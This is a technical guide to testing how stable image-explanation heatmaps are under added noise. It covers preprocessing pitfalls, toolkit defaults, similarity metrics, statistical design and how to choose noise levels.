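Gaussian noise can push a pixel value below black or above white. Clipping replaces such a value with the nearest valid one. For a black pixel, half of the draws are negative, and clipping sets all of them to zero. The positive draws remain, so the pixel becomes brighter on average:

average shift = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

At a sigma of 0.1, clipping brightens black pixels by an average of about 10 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. It darkens white pixels by the same amount, so the image loses contrast. The effect fades quickly away from the ends of the range. A pixel one sigma above black brightens by 0.08σ on average, and a pixel two sigmas above black brightens by less than 0.01σ.

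The shift matters because it is the same for every black pixel, so it does not average out. Clipped noise on a black pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.58σ. Over 100 black pixels, the random part of the average falls to 0.058σ, while the shift stays at 0.4σ, nearly seven times as large. In handwritten digits or X-rays with large black backgrounds, a heatmap may therefore change partly because the background is brighter. Clipping also halves the noise's mean squared value on black pixels, so an all-black image would have a PSNR 3 dB higher than in the table.

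Leaving the values unclipped keeps the noise Gaussian but gives the model pixel values that no real image contains. It can also break an assumption of the explainer. The LRP variant that Dombrowski and colleagues use has a first-layer rule based on the lowest and highest valid pixel values. The terms in this rule cannot be negative for valid pixels, but a value below black can make them negative. Clipping is better for this explainer and for imitating a real camera, while unclipped noise is better for checking the σ‖H‖ formula.

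### Rounding and resizing

Saving a noisy image in an 8-bit format rounds each value to a whole number from 0 to 255. The rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps, which hardly matters at a noise level of 0.025, where sigma is 6.4 steps. Rounding matters a lot for faint noise. If the clean image is also 8-bit, a value changes only if the noise exceeds half a step, so about 30% of values stay the same at a noise level of 0.005, and about 95% do at 0.001.

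Some conversions drop the fraction instead of rounding, which darkens the image by half a step on average. Unless the code clips the values first, a conversion can also wrap 260 around to 4, which turns a nearly white pixel nearly black. JPEG compression alters the noise further because it discards fine detail. Keeping the noisy image in memory as floating-point numbers avoids all these problems.

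Resizing a noisy image also changes the noise. Shrinking an image from 448 × 448 to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of four pixels halves sigma, so a stated sigma of 0.1 is 0.05 by the time the image reaches the model. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels leaves sigma unchanged but spreads each noise value over a 7 × 7 block. This makes the noise blotchy, and a filter that averages neighbouring pixels no longer removes much of it.

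The simplest order is to resize and crop the image, scale its values to the range 0 to 1, add the noise, clip if required and then normalise. Sigma is then a fraction of the full pixel range, and every value that reaches the model has its own noise sample.

### What common toolkits do by default

Captum, a library of explainers for the PyTorch framework, includes a max-sensitivity function. By default it adds uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02, makes ten noisy copies and returns the largest change in the heatmap relative to the clean heatmap's size. It does not clip. The noise is in the units of whatever array the user passes in:

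- With values from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.0115, or 2.9 steps of an 8-bit image.
- With ImageNet normalisation, it is about 0.0026 of the range, or 0.7 steps.
- With values from 0 to 255, it is about 0.01 steps, so the test would probably find nearly any explainer stable.

To run a Gaussian test, the user has to supply a noise function.

The max-sensitivity measure in Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, uses 200 noisy copies by default. Its documentation lists Gaussian noise as the default but is inconsistent about the amount. The measure sets `lower_bound` to 0.2, but that is a parameter of the uniform noise function. The Gaussian noise function instead uses `perturb_std`, which defaults to 0.01. Uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 would have a standard deviation of 0.115, more than eleven times the Gaussian default. Users of this measure should set the noise function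 and its size explicitly, and treat published scores from "default settings" with caution. In attribench, another evaluation toolkit, the user sets the radius of the uniform noise.

General image libraries may use much stronger noise. Albumentations' *GaussNoise*, which people mainly use to vary training images, draws a random sigma between 0.2 and 0.44 of the maximum value by default. The maximum is 255 for 8-bit images and 1.0 for floating-point images, so a floating-point image with values up to 255 would get noise 255 times too weak. The noise can be the same in all three colour channels, which changes a pixel's brightness, or drawn separately for each channel, which also changes its colour.

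### What to report

Someone repeating the test needs to know:

- the distribution of the noise, its standard deviation and the value range to which that refers
- whether each colour channel has its own draws
- the size of the model's input, and where in the preprocessing the noise comes in
- whether the code clips or rounds the noisy values
- the number of draws per image, the random seed, and the version and settings of any toolkit

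A full statement can be short: "We added Gaussian noise with sigma 0.025 on a 0 to 1 scale, drawn separately for each of the 3 × 224 × 224 values, after resizing and before normalisation. We clipped the noisy values to the range 0 to 1 and did not round them. We used ten draws per image and seed 0."

Dombrowski and colleagues give the distribution and the formula for sigma but don't mention clipping or normalisation. This probably matters little, because their noise level is a fraction of the range, and at a level of 0.025, clipping would shift even a black pixel by only about 0.01 on average.

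The noise that reaches the model is also worth measuring, as the root-mean-square difference between the clean and noisy inputs after undoing the normalisation. For an intended sigma of 0.025, a result near 0.0056 suggests that the code added the noise after normalisation, and a result near 0.0001 suggests that it treated 0.025 as a sigma on the 0 to 255 scale. A result slightly below 0.025 is normal if the code clips pixel values.

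## How to compare the clean and the noisy heatmap

The same pair of heatmaps can score as nearly identical or almost unrelated, depending on the preprocessing and the similarity metric. Published tests differ in both, so their scores are often not comparable even at the same noise level.

### Preparing the heatmaps

Most explainers give some pixels positive scores and others negative ones. Some tests keep the signs, while others compare absolute values. Suppose two explainers produce the same clean heatmap for a four-pixel image, and noise then changes their heatmaps in different ways.

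| Heatmap | Pixel scores | PCC with clean, signed | PCC with clean, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, both explainers | 4, −3, 1, 0 | | |
| Noisy, explainer A | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Noisy, explainer B | 1, −4, 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

With signs, explainer B looks more stable. With absolute values, explainer A's heatmap has not changed at all.

Keeping or dropping the signs also makes a large difference in real heatmaps. Yeh and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps from a trained ResNet-50 network with those from a copy whose final layer had random weights. The average rank correlation was 0.17 for signed values and 0.57 for absolute values. Absolute values probably agree more because the two networks share their earlier layers and react strongly to the same edges, even when they react in opposite directions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports rank correlation both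 ways, which is the safest option. A test that reports only one should use the version that matches the heatmap people will see.

A gradient heatmap of a colour image has three values per pixel, one for each channel, so there is also a choice of how to combine them. If the values are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, their sum is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 1 and their largest absolute value is 0.5. Taking absolute values before the sum gives a different heatmap from taking them afterwards, because signed values can cancel.

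Normalisation matters for any comparison measure that depends on the size of the heatmap values. Scaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 is common, but it moves the zero point of a signed heatmap. If the clean values run from −1 to 3 and the noisy ones from −3 to 1, an unimportant pixel with a value of 0 becomes 0.25 in the clean heatmap and 0.75 in the noisy one. Dividing each heatmap by its largest absolute value keeps zero at zero. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* instead divides each heatmap by its sum, which works for non-negative values but can produce very large values if positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

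A few extreme pixels can dominate the result. For example, suppose two heatmaps of 1,000 pixels both have a score of 100 at the same pixel and unrelated random values with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere else. Their PCC is 0.91, but capping all values at 3 lowers it to about 0.01. A common rule is to cap each heatmap at its 99th percentile. The tester should use the same rule for both heatmaps and choose it before seeing any scores.

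Comparing explainers also requires a common resolution. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluate explainers for document-reading models and sum the fine-grained scores within fixed groups, such as image patches of 16 × 16 pixels with three channels. They argue that a comparison is fair only over the same groups, because perturbation-based explainers produce coarser heatmaps. Grouping raises the similarity of noisy pixel-level heatmaps, since much of the fluctuation within each group cancels out. If people will look at the pixel-level heatmap, the ungrouped score is worth reporting too.

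### Similarity scores and what they miss

**Pearson correlation (PCC)** measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores. For heatmaps a and b with means ā and b̄,

PCC = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

The pixel-by-pixel Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) ignores a change in overall scale, and large values dominate it. It compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, so shifting a fine-grained heatmap by one pixel can bring the score close to 0. Some papers compute the PCC of two histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in the heatmaps, and those values can't be compared with a pixel-by-pixel PCC.

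**Spearman correlation** is the PCC of the scores' ranks. Using ranks removes the influence of outliers, but it also makes every pixel count equally. A 224 × 224 heatmap has 50,176 pixels, and if most of them are close to zero, their arbitrary order largely determines the result.

The way tied pixels are ranked also affects the correlation. Suppose 80% of each heatmap is zero, the important 20% do not overlap at all, and the important pixels are scattered evenly over the image. If tied pixels share their average rank, the correlation is about −0.25. If the code breaks ties by position in the array, it is about +0.26, because the zero pixels then appear to be in the same order in both heatmaps.

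**Mean squared error (MSE)** is the average squared difference between corresponding scores. It depends on normalisation, since an explainer that outputs small scores gets a small error. If both heatmaps have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the MSE is exactly 2 × (1 − PCC) and adds no information beyond the PCC.

**Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares small windows of the two heatmaps and averages the results. For windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂,

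SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

The constants c₁ and c₂ in SSIM prevent division by zero, but they also raise the score of nearly flat windows, so a high SSIM may mean only that most of the heatmap is flat. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) uses 11 × 11 pixel windows, with c₁ = 0.01² and c₂ = 0.03², on heatmaps scaled from 0 to 1. With these settings, two unrelated windows with equal means and a standard deviation of 0.1 score 0.04. If one extreme pixel elsewhere makes the scaling shrink all the other values tenfold, the same windows score 0.82.

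**Top-k overlap** is the fraction of the k most important pixels that the two heatmaps have in common. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of common pixels by the number that appear in at least one of the two top-k sets. If 50 of the top 100 pixels are the same, the overlap is 50% but the Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33. Both ignore everything outside the top k and count an important pixel that moves one position over as a complete miss. The expected overlap of two unrelated random heatmaps is k divided by the number of pixels in the image, so k is easier to interpret as a percentage of the image.

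Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar computed three of these scores for the same heatmaps. The figures below are averages over rotation, shifting, brightening, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, for ImageNet photographs whose predicted class stayed the same.

| Explainer | SSIM | Spearman, as published | Spearman, original scale | Jaccard, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
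| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The published Spearman values appear to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar define this rescaling as (correlation + 1)/2, and their combined score equals the average of the three published columns only if the Spearman column is already rescaled. A correlation of 0.16 on the original scale gives little support for their conclusion that LIME preserves the ranking of features comparatively well while its heatmaps shift in space. SSIM is the only score that clearly separates LIME from Integrated Gradients, and it is also the most affected by scaling.

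The way the test selects values explains Grad-CAM's low Jaccard index more simply than instability does. The test takes the top 100 of 150,528 values, counting the three colour channels separately. Grad-CAM gives one score per pixel, so each score appears three times and the top 100 values cover only about 33 pixels. In the convolutional networks tested, Grad-CAM's original grid is 7 × 7, so these pixels cluster around the centre of the strongest cell. If noise makes another cell slightly stronger than that one, the overlap can fall almost to zero while the heatmap looks much the same.

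**Rank-biased overlap (RBO)** compares two ranked lists and gives more weight to the top. Sarkar and colleagues divide the clean image into segments, keep those segments for the noisy image and rank them by average heatmap value. If A(d) is the share of segments that the top d of both lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A(d)

*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) explains that a small persistence p puts nearly all the weight on the top of the lists, while a large p spreads it further down. With p = 0.9, which Sarkar and colleagues use, swapping the top two segments lowers the score by 0.1, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by only 0.005.

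They prefer ranks to a distance between heatmaps because the distance may not match how much the order of the segments changes. In one of their examples, the order changes a lot but the distance does not reflect it. In another, the order is stable but the distance is large. But RBO does not measure movement within a segment, and it gives a tiny segment as much weight as a large one.

On a short list, RBO has a narrower range than 0 to 1. *GUDA* (2026) gives a maximum of about 0.815 for 16 items at p = 0.9, so even identical rankings score below 1. With 100 segments, the maximum is practically 1. The minimum is above zero because two complete rankings of the same items must overlap further down. For 16 items, the minimum is about 0.15, and random rankings average 0.32. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) rescales RBO by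 subtracting the minimum and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the minimum.

PCC and top-k overlap are a reasonable choice for a typical noise test, because PCC compares the whole pattern and top-k overlap compares the pixels a reader notices first.

### Measures that involve the size of the noise

For a heatmap M, an image x and a distance r, the formula for max-sensitivity is

max-sensitivity = max ‖M(y) − M(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

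The local Lipschitz ratio divides each change by the size of the alteration before taking the maximum:

Lipschitz ratio = max ‖M(y) − M(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

Max-sensitivity is therefore at most r times the Lipschitz ratio. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite as long as the heatmap's scores do, whereas the ratio can be infinite where a ReLU network's gradient jumps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare explainers with one another, because they warn that no single value of it is universally desirable.

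Neither formula corrects for the scale of the heatmap, so multiplying every score by ten makes both results ten times larger. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also report relative input stability, which divides the percentage change in the heatmap by the percentage change in the image. Lower values mean a more stable heatmap on both this measure and max-sensitivity, but the two give opposite rankings for two variants of Integrated Gradients on the network ResNet101. IDGI, which weights pixels by their squared gradients, has a max-sensitivity of 0.010, against 0.175 for a variant that blurs the image along its path. Its relative input stability is worse, at 18.7 against 12.5.

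Random sampling never finds the true worst case for a large image. Myana and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 0.69 for Integrated Gradients on ResNet101, using 50 random perturbations per image. A directed search reached 2.04 with the same limit on how much each pixel could change and the added requirement that the predicted class stay the same. Across six networks, the directed search found values 1.8 to 3.7 times as high as random sampling did. These values are still lower bounds, since a better search might find higher ones.

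The sampled maximum also rises with the number of draws. If the change in a heatmap varies roughly normally between draws, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest change is on average 0.65 in 10 draws, 0.72 in 50 and 0.77 in 200. Max-sensitivity scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of draws. The default scores from Captum and Quantus are not comparable, because their numbers of draws differ. A mean or a fixed percentile does not rise this way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the largest ratio with 200 evaluations for most explainers but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, because those were slower. The smaller search probably understates how unstable LIME and SHAP are.

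Dividing by the length of the noise causes a different problem in a degradation curve. The table shows a made-up example for a CIFAR-10 image, with heatmaps scaled to length 1.

| Sigma | Length of the noise | Change in the heatmap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The heatmap gets steadily worse, but the ratio of its change to the noise halves, because the change levels off once the clean and noisy heatmaps have little in common, while the noise keeps growing. In ReLU networks, the change can grow roughly with the square root of sigma, so the ratio can fall from the start, halving whenever sigma quadruples. A degradation curve should therefore show the similarity itself, not a ratio.

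### Upper and lower reference points

A PCC of 0.7 could be poor for one explainer and the best possible result for another. Two reference points make such a score interpretable, and both must be computed with the same preparation and similarity score as the noise test.

The upper reference is the similarity between repeated runs on the clean image, which is 1 for a deterministic explainer. For an explainer that samples at random, you can follow *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which runs LIME several times with the same image, settings and segments but different random samples. It then averages the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs).

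This reference value depends on the explainer and the score. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) measures agreement over 10 runs on each of 100 images, using the ten superpixels with the largest average weights. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings agree, was 0.889 for LIME and 0.723 for a variant called LIME-G. These values correspond to average Spearman correlations of about 0.88 and 0.69. Comparing all the superpixels in the image would probably give lower agreement.

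*GLIME* shows two LIME heatmaps of the same ImageNet photograph, computed with only the random seed changed. Their Jaccard index is 0.38, even with 16,384 samples per run. Using the same seed for the clean and noisy images can remove much of this variation, but the result then applies only to that set of random masks.

The lower reference is the average similarity between clean heatmaps of unrelated images. It shows how much agreement comes from the general form of an explainer's heatmaps. Blurry heatmaps score high because broad shapes overlap easily. For example, two round blobs whose centres are 30 pixels apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87 if each has a standard deviation of 40 pixels, but practically 0 if each has a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

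Heatmaps that favour the middle of the picture also score high, since photographers tend to put the subject there. Researchers who predict where people look have the same problem. *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric* (2017) notes that uncorrected scores tend to reward maps with more activity in the centre. To account for this, *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) measures how much a model improves on a map that marks only the centre. It also finds that sparser maps overlap less with the true map, so a sparse heatmap can score lower on some metrics.

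The position between the two references is

adjusted score = (observed − lower) / (upper − lower)

Suppose Grad-CAM has an observed PCC of 0.9, with lower and upper references of 0.6 and 1.0. LIME has an observed PCC of 0.6, with references of 0.1 and 0.8. The adjusted scores are 0.75 and 0.71, so most of the apparent difference disappears. The adjusted score becomes erratic when the references are close together, so it should appear beside the raw values.

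The tester can also compare the effect of noise with the disagreement between explainers. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six explainers and four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If noise lowers the correlation between an explainer's clean and noisy heatmaps to 0.5, it has changed the heatmap by roughly as much as switching explainers might. The comparison is rough unless the tester measures both correlations on the same images.

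### How many draws and how many images

The similarity score varies between images and between draws of noise on the same image. If these standard deviations are s and t, the standard error of the average over N images with m draws each is

√(s²/N + t²/(Nm))

For example, if s = 0.15 and t = 0.10, the standard error for 100 images with one draw each is 0.018. Ten draws per image lower it only to 0.015 and take ten times as much computation. Using the same amount of computation on 1,000 images with one draw each lowers it to 0.006. For an overall average, adding images is therefore usually better than adding draws. Several draws per image are still necessary for any claim about a single image, and for finding images whose heatmaps change only occasionally.

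Confidence intervals should treat the image as the unit, because draws on the same image are not independent. A simple method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly picks N images at random with replacement, keeps all the draws of each image together and recomputes the average. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. In the example with 100 images and ten draws each, treating the 1,000 scores as independent would make the interval almost three times too narrow.

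To compare explainers, the tester should give them exactly the same noisy images and compute the difference in similarity for each image. Suppose two explainers average 0.80 and 0.77 over 100 images, both with a standard deviation of 0.15 between images, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. When the scores are paired by image, the standard error of the difference is 0.0095, so the gap is about three standard errors. If each explainer were tested on a separate set of 100 images, the standard error would be 0.021, and the same gap could easily be chance.

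Sarkar and colleagues report the median over images, which a few extreme images cannot distort. But the median may hardly move even if the heatmap collapses on 20% of images, so a low percentile such as the tenth is worth reporting as well. Any averaging should come after each noisy heatmap has been compared with the clean one, because averaging the noisy heatmaps first smooths them and makes the explainer look more stable than it is.

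### The cost, and a cheaper proxy

Myana and colleagues estimate how much computation a stability test needs for explainers that follow a path, such as Integrated Gradients. With 100 images, 50 perturbations per image and 200 steps along each path, the test takes 100 × 50 × 200 = 1,000,000 evaluations, each with a forward and a backward pass. A degradation curve with five noise levels would take five million. A plain gradient needs only one evaluation per heatmap, so the test at a single noise level takes 5,000.

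As a cheaper proxy, they estimate how grainy the clean heatmap is, which takes one heatmap per image and no perturbations. That is 20,000 evaluations, a fiftieth of the full test. One version slides this filter over the heatmap:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

The filter outputs zero wherever the heatmap is flat or slopes evenly, so its output is mostly fine-grained variation. The squares of its weights add up to 36, so independent noise with variance v produces an output with variance 36v. Dividing the average squared output by 36 recovers v. The final score is −log₁₀(v), which is higher for cleaner heatmaps. A second version, based on principal component analysis of small patches, gave similar results.

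Over 36 combinations of network and explainer, the filter-based score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with stability measured by max-sensitivity. With relative input stability, the correlation was 0.52, and it fell to 0.17 when the researchers' own explainer was left out. Scale may explain much of the difference, because dividing every heatmap value by ten raises the filter-based score by 2 and cuts max-sensitivity to a tenth, even though noise disturbs the pattern exactly as much as before.

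A clean-looking heatmap can also be unstable, because a smooth blob that jumps from one side of the image to the other has almost no grain in either position. A single important pixel, however, counts as noise. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee that a heatmap is faithful or highlights the right place. On ResNet101, IDGI's heatmaps had much less grain (a score of 9.4) than those of Integrated Gradients (6.6), but their average overlap with the labelled object was only 0.02, against 0.08 for Integrated Gradients. The proxy may help in deciding which explainers to test first, but it cannot replace explaining the noisy images.

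## How to choose the noise levels

The noise level can decide the result of a test. Every explainer looks stable when the noise is low enough, and the classifier no longer recognises the image when it is high enough. The four common rules for choosing a level in between are to keep the model's output roughly unchanged, keep the noise invisible to people, match the noise expected in use, or adopt a conventional value such as 0.02. These rules can lead to levels that differ by a factor of ten or more.

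### Keeping the model's output roughly unchanged

If the model's output stays the same, a change in the heatmap can't be blamed on a changed prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues chose their levels this way, using a sweep:

1. They added Gaussian noise with a given sigma to all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.
2. They measured the network's accuracy on the noisy images and the average correlation between clean and noisy heatmaps.
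3. They did the same for other values of sigma and plotted both results against the noise level.
4. They kept the interval from 0.005 to 0.025, where accuracy falls mildly but the correlation falls sharply.

Their main results use three levels from this interval. For a ReLU network trained without measures to stabilise its heatmaps, the average correlation of the gradient heatmaps was 0.73 at noise level 0.005, 0.57 at 0.01 and 0.32 at 0.025. Even at the lowest level, the correlation had fallen more than a quarter of the way from 1 to 0.

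This rule works for any kind of noise. Turning pixels black or white reduces accuracy much more than adding faint Gaussian noise does, which is why the researchers altered so few pixels in their salt-and-pepper test.

The rule doesn't give a number for "mild", so two testers could read different intervals off the same plot. Accuracy can also understate how many predictions change, because some changes cancel out. If noise makes 6% of the images go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points although at least 10% of the labels have changed. Accuracy also stays the same when a prediction's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.55 but its label doesn't change.

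Step 4 also selects levels at which heatmaps change a lot. This was reasonable for Dombrowski and colleagues, who wanted to compare ways of training a network and needed room for improvement. But someone testing whether an explainer is stable shouldn't choose levels by how unstable its heatmaps are.

The interval from 0.005 to 0.025 does not carry over to other models. Dombrowski and colleagues trained more than 100 versions of the same architecture on the same dataset, and the correlation at 0.025 ranged from 0.32 to 0.94.

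| Network | Clean accuracy | Correlation at 0.005 | At 0.01 | At 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no stabilising measures | 85.8% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Smooth units, moderate curvature penalty | 85.6% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Smooth units, strong curvature penalty | 82.4% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The first two networks are almost equally accurate, but the interval covers a steep part of one curve and a fairly flat part of the other. Someone testing only the third network would need stronger noise to see much degradation.

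The accuracy curve also depends on the dataset. Larger images let a network average the noise over more pixels, which may make it more tolerant. A dataset with many similar classes, such as dog breeds, may make the network less tolerant, because a small change in the scores can change the predicted label. Training on noisy images also changes the noise level at which accuracy starts to fall.

### Keeping the noise invisible to people

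The best argument for testing with invisible noise is that people expect images that look identical to have the same heatmap, but "invisible" is hard to define.

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, set a limit of 2/255 for changes designed to alter a heatmap, and describe such changes as imperceptible. No pixel value may change by more than two steps of an 8-bit image. Gaussian noise has no such maximum, so there are at least two ways to translate the limit:

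- If sigma is two steps (a noise level of 0.0078), about a third of the values change by more than two steps. In a 224 × 224 colour image, the largest change is typically about nine steps.
- If the largest change is typically two steps, sigma is only about 0.43 steps (a noise level of 0.0017). Saving the image in an 8-bit format would then leave about three quarters of the values unchanged.

The two levels differ by a factor of almost five.

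Visibility also depends on the picture and the screen. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky can be invisible in grass. When a radiologist stretches a quarter of the value range over the screen's full brightness, the noise on the screen becomes four times as strong. The only way to be sure that noise is imperceptible is to test it on viewers. Without a test, the claim rests on the researchers' own impression. The tester can show viewers a clean and a noisy copy side by side in random order and ask which is noisy. If they are right about half the time, they are guessing.

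Noise too faint for people to see may still affect a model's output. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that convolutional networks can use high-frequency parts of an image that have little to do with human perception. Faint noise may disturb those parts. A more robust model's output, however, may stay the same even when the noise is clearly visible. It is therefore sensible to also require that the noise be invisible, but the tester still has to check the class scores.

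### Matching the noise expected in use

For a model that will work with one camera or scanner, the most relevant level is the noise of that device. An easy way to measure it is to take two photographs of a still scene with the same settings and subtract one from the other. The difference contains the noise of both, so its standard deviation is √2 times sigma. For example, if the standard deviation of the difference is 2.5 steps, sigma is about 1.8 steps, which is a noise level of 0.007.

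Comparing heatmaps of both photographs is even better, because real sensor noise differs somewhat from the Gaussian noise that the test adds. Bright areas usually fluctuate more than dark ones, and the camera's processing spreads each error over neighbouring pixels.

Testers who have no particular device in mind might turn to ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately damaged ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created it to measure how well classifiers cope with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise is one of the types. The code that generates the images uses these values of sigma, on a 0 to 1 scale:

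| Severity | Sigma | Sigma, 0 to 255 | Multiple of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 15 |

Even severity 1 is more than three times the highest level in the CIFAR-10 interval. At severity 5, clipping alone brightens a black pixel by about 15% of the pixel range on average. These levels suit a benchmark meant to challenge classifiers, but in a heatmap test they would probably change many of the predictions as well as the heatmaps.

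The ready-made images also include only one noisy copy of each photograph at each severity, so anyone who wants several draws has to generate the noise themselves. TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, offers the images as 8-bit files of 224 × 224 pixels, with a separate set for each severity.

Repetto and colleagues chose corruptions for their relevance to medicine. They tested speckle noise from irregularities in sensors and electronics, JPEG compression from storage, and reduced contrast from lighting or scanner settings. None of these is additive Gaussian noise. Speckle is the closest, but it is usually stronger where the image is brighter. The results therefore can't be placed on a Gaussian degradation curve.

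The team applied each corruption at its default strength to every test image in three medical datasets. The results below are for skin images and the ResNet-50 network, which had an accuracy of 0.91 on clean images.

| Corruption | Accuracy | SSIM, Grad-CAM | SSIM, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

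Grad-CAM's similarity falls along with accuracy, so some of the change in its heatmaps may reflect changed predictions. This is the main problem with realistic noise, because the test no longer isolates the explainer if the noise is strong enough to make the classifier fail. SmoothGrad's similarity is almost the same for all three corruptions, although one hardly affects accuracy and another lowers it by 18 points. Much of the gap between SmoothGrad's similarity and 1 may therefore come from variation between runs, which a second run on the clean images would reveal.

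The study also shows that the same corruption can affect models very differently. Across eight networks, speckle noise lowered accuracy on the skin images by 14 to 21 points, and JPEG compression by 10 to 21.

### Using a conventional value

Many papers use a small fixed radius. For max-sensitivity, Martino and Tschiatschek use a radius of 0.02 and ten draws, which are also Captum's defaults, and give no reason for these values. Software probably helps spread such conventions. For example, Saifullah and colleagues build on Captum's max-sensitivity function and use uniform noise.

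Using a conventional noise level makes papers easier to compare and avoids the need for a pilot study. It also prevents researchers from picking a level that favours their own explainer. But the convention only helps if everyone applies it to the same value range and the same kind of noise. Even then, a radius of 0.02 may be negligible for one model and disruptive for another.

Testing at a single radius also can't show whether a ranking of explainers holds at other radii. At 0.02, Martino and Tschiatschek's new explainer had a lower median max-sensitivity than Integrated Gradients on two networks and a higher one on four. Those rankings might differ at 0.005 or 0.05, so a conventional radius is most useful as one of several tested.

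### Recipes meant for smoothing

Two well-known recipes look as if they could set the level of test noise, but both serve to produce better heatmaps.

SmoothGrad usually adds noise of 10–20% of the value range. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, found that this much noise is enough to push images across the model's decision boundary and significantly reduce accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works well partly because it picks up strong gradients near that boundary. Crossing the boundary is a problem for a stability test, because the test would then compare explanations of different predictions.

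NoiseGrad, their own explainer, leaves the image alone and adds noise to the network. It multiplies every weight by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, computes a heatmap, and averages the heatmaps from many such altered networks. To set the standard deviation s of these multipliers, Bykov and colleagues use the relative accuracy drop:

AD(s) = 1 − (accuracy at s − chance accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance accuracy)

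The recommended noise level lowers a network's accuracy by about 5% of the gap between its clean accuracy and chance. With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%. A network with a clean accuracy of 90% has an 80-point gap, so its accuracy should fall by four points, to 86%.

This resembles the rule of keeping the output roughly unchanged, but its purpose is the opposite, because Bykov and colleagues want enough noise to bring some of the altered networks' decision boundaries close to the image. The result also can't be converted into a pixel noise level, because it describes relative changes to weights. In one of their examples, it is a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.4. The formula is still useful for a noise test because it makes accuracy losses comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes.

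### A procedure for a new model

A tester can use the model's output to set the highest noise level, use rounding and variation between reruns to set the lowest, and include the noise level expected in use if it lies between them. The pilot images should be separate from the test images.

A pilot test on a few hundred images determines the highest noise level to use. The experimenter adds noise to the images over a wide range of levels and records, at each level, how many predicted labels change and how far the target class score moves. The score change is easiest to interpret as a share of the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores on the clean image. The experimenter sets limits for both measurements before looking at the results, and the highest level that meets both limits is the ceiling. This step takes little compute because it needs no heatmaps. For 500 images at seven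 levels, it takes 3,500 forward passes, plus 500 for the clean images.

**The lowest level.** Noise with a sigma well below half an 8-bit step has little practical meaning, because rounding would remove most of it when the image is saved. At a sigma of half a step, which is a noise level of about 0.002, roughly a third of the values would still change after rounding. If the explainer samples at random, its heatmaps also vary between runs, and below a certain noise level this variation hides the effect of the noise. Taking more samples per heatmap lowers that level.

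**The spacing.** Multiply by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. For K levels between a floor f and a ceiling c, numbered from k = 0 to K − 1,

level k = f × (c/f)^(k/(K − 1))

Similarity often falls fastest at low noise levels, especially in ReLU networks. Doubling the noise level from 0.002 up to 0.032 gives five levels, three of them below 0.009, while five evenly spaced levels over the same range would include only one below 0.009.

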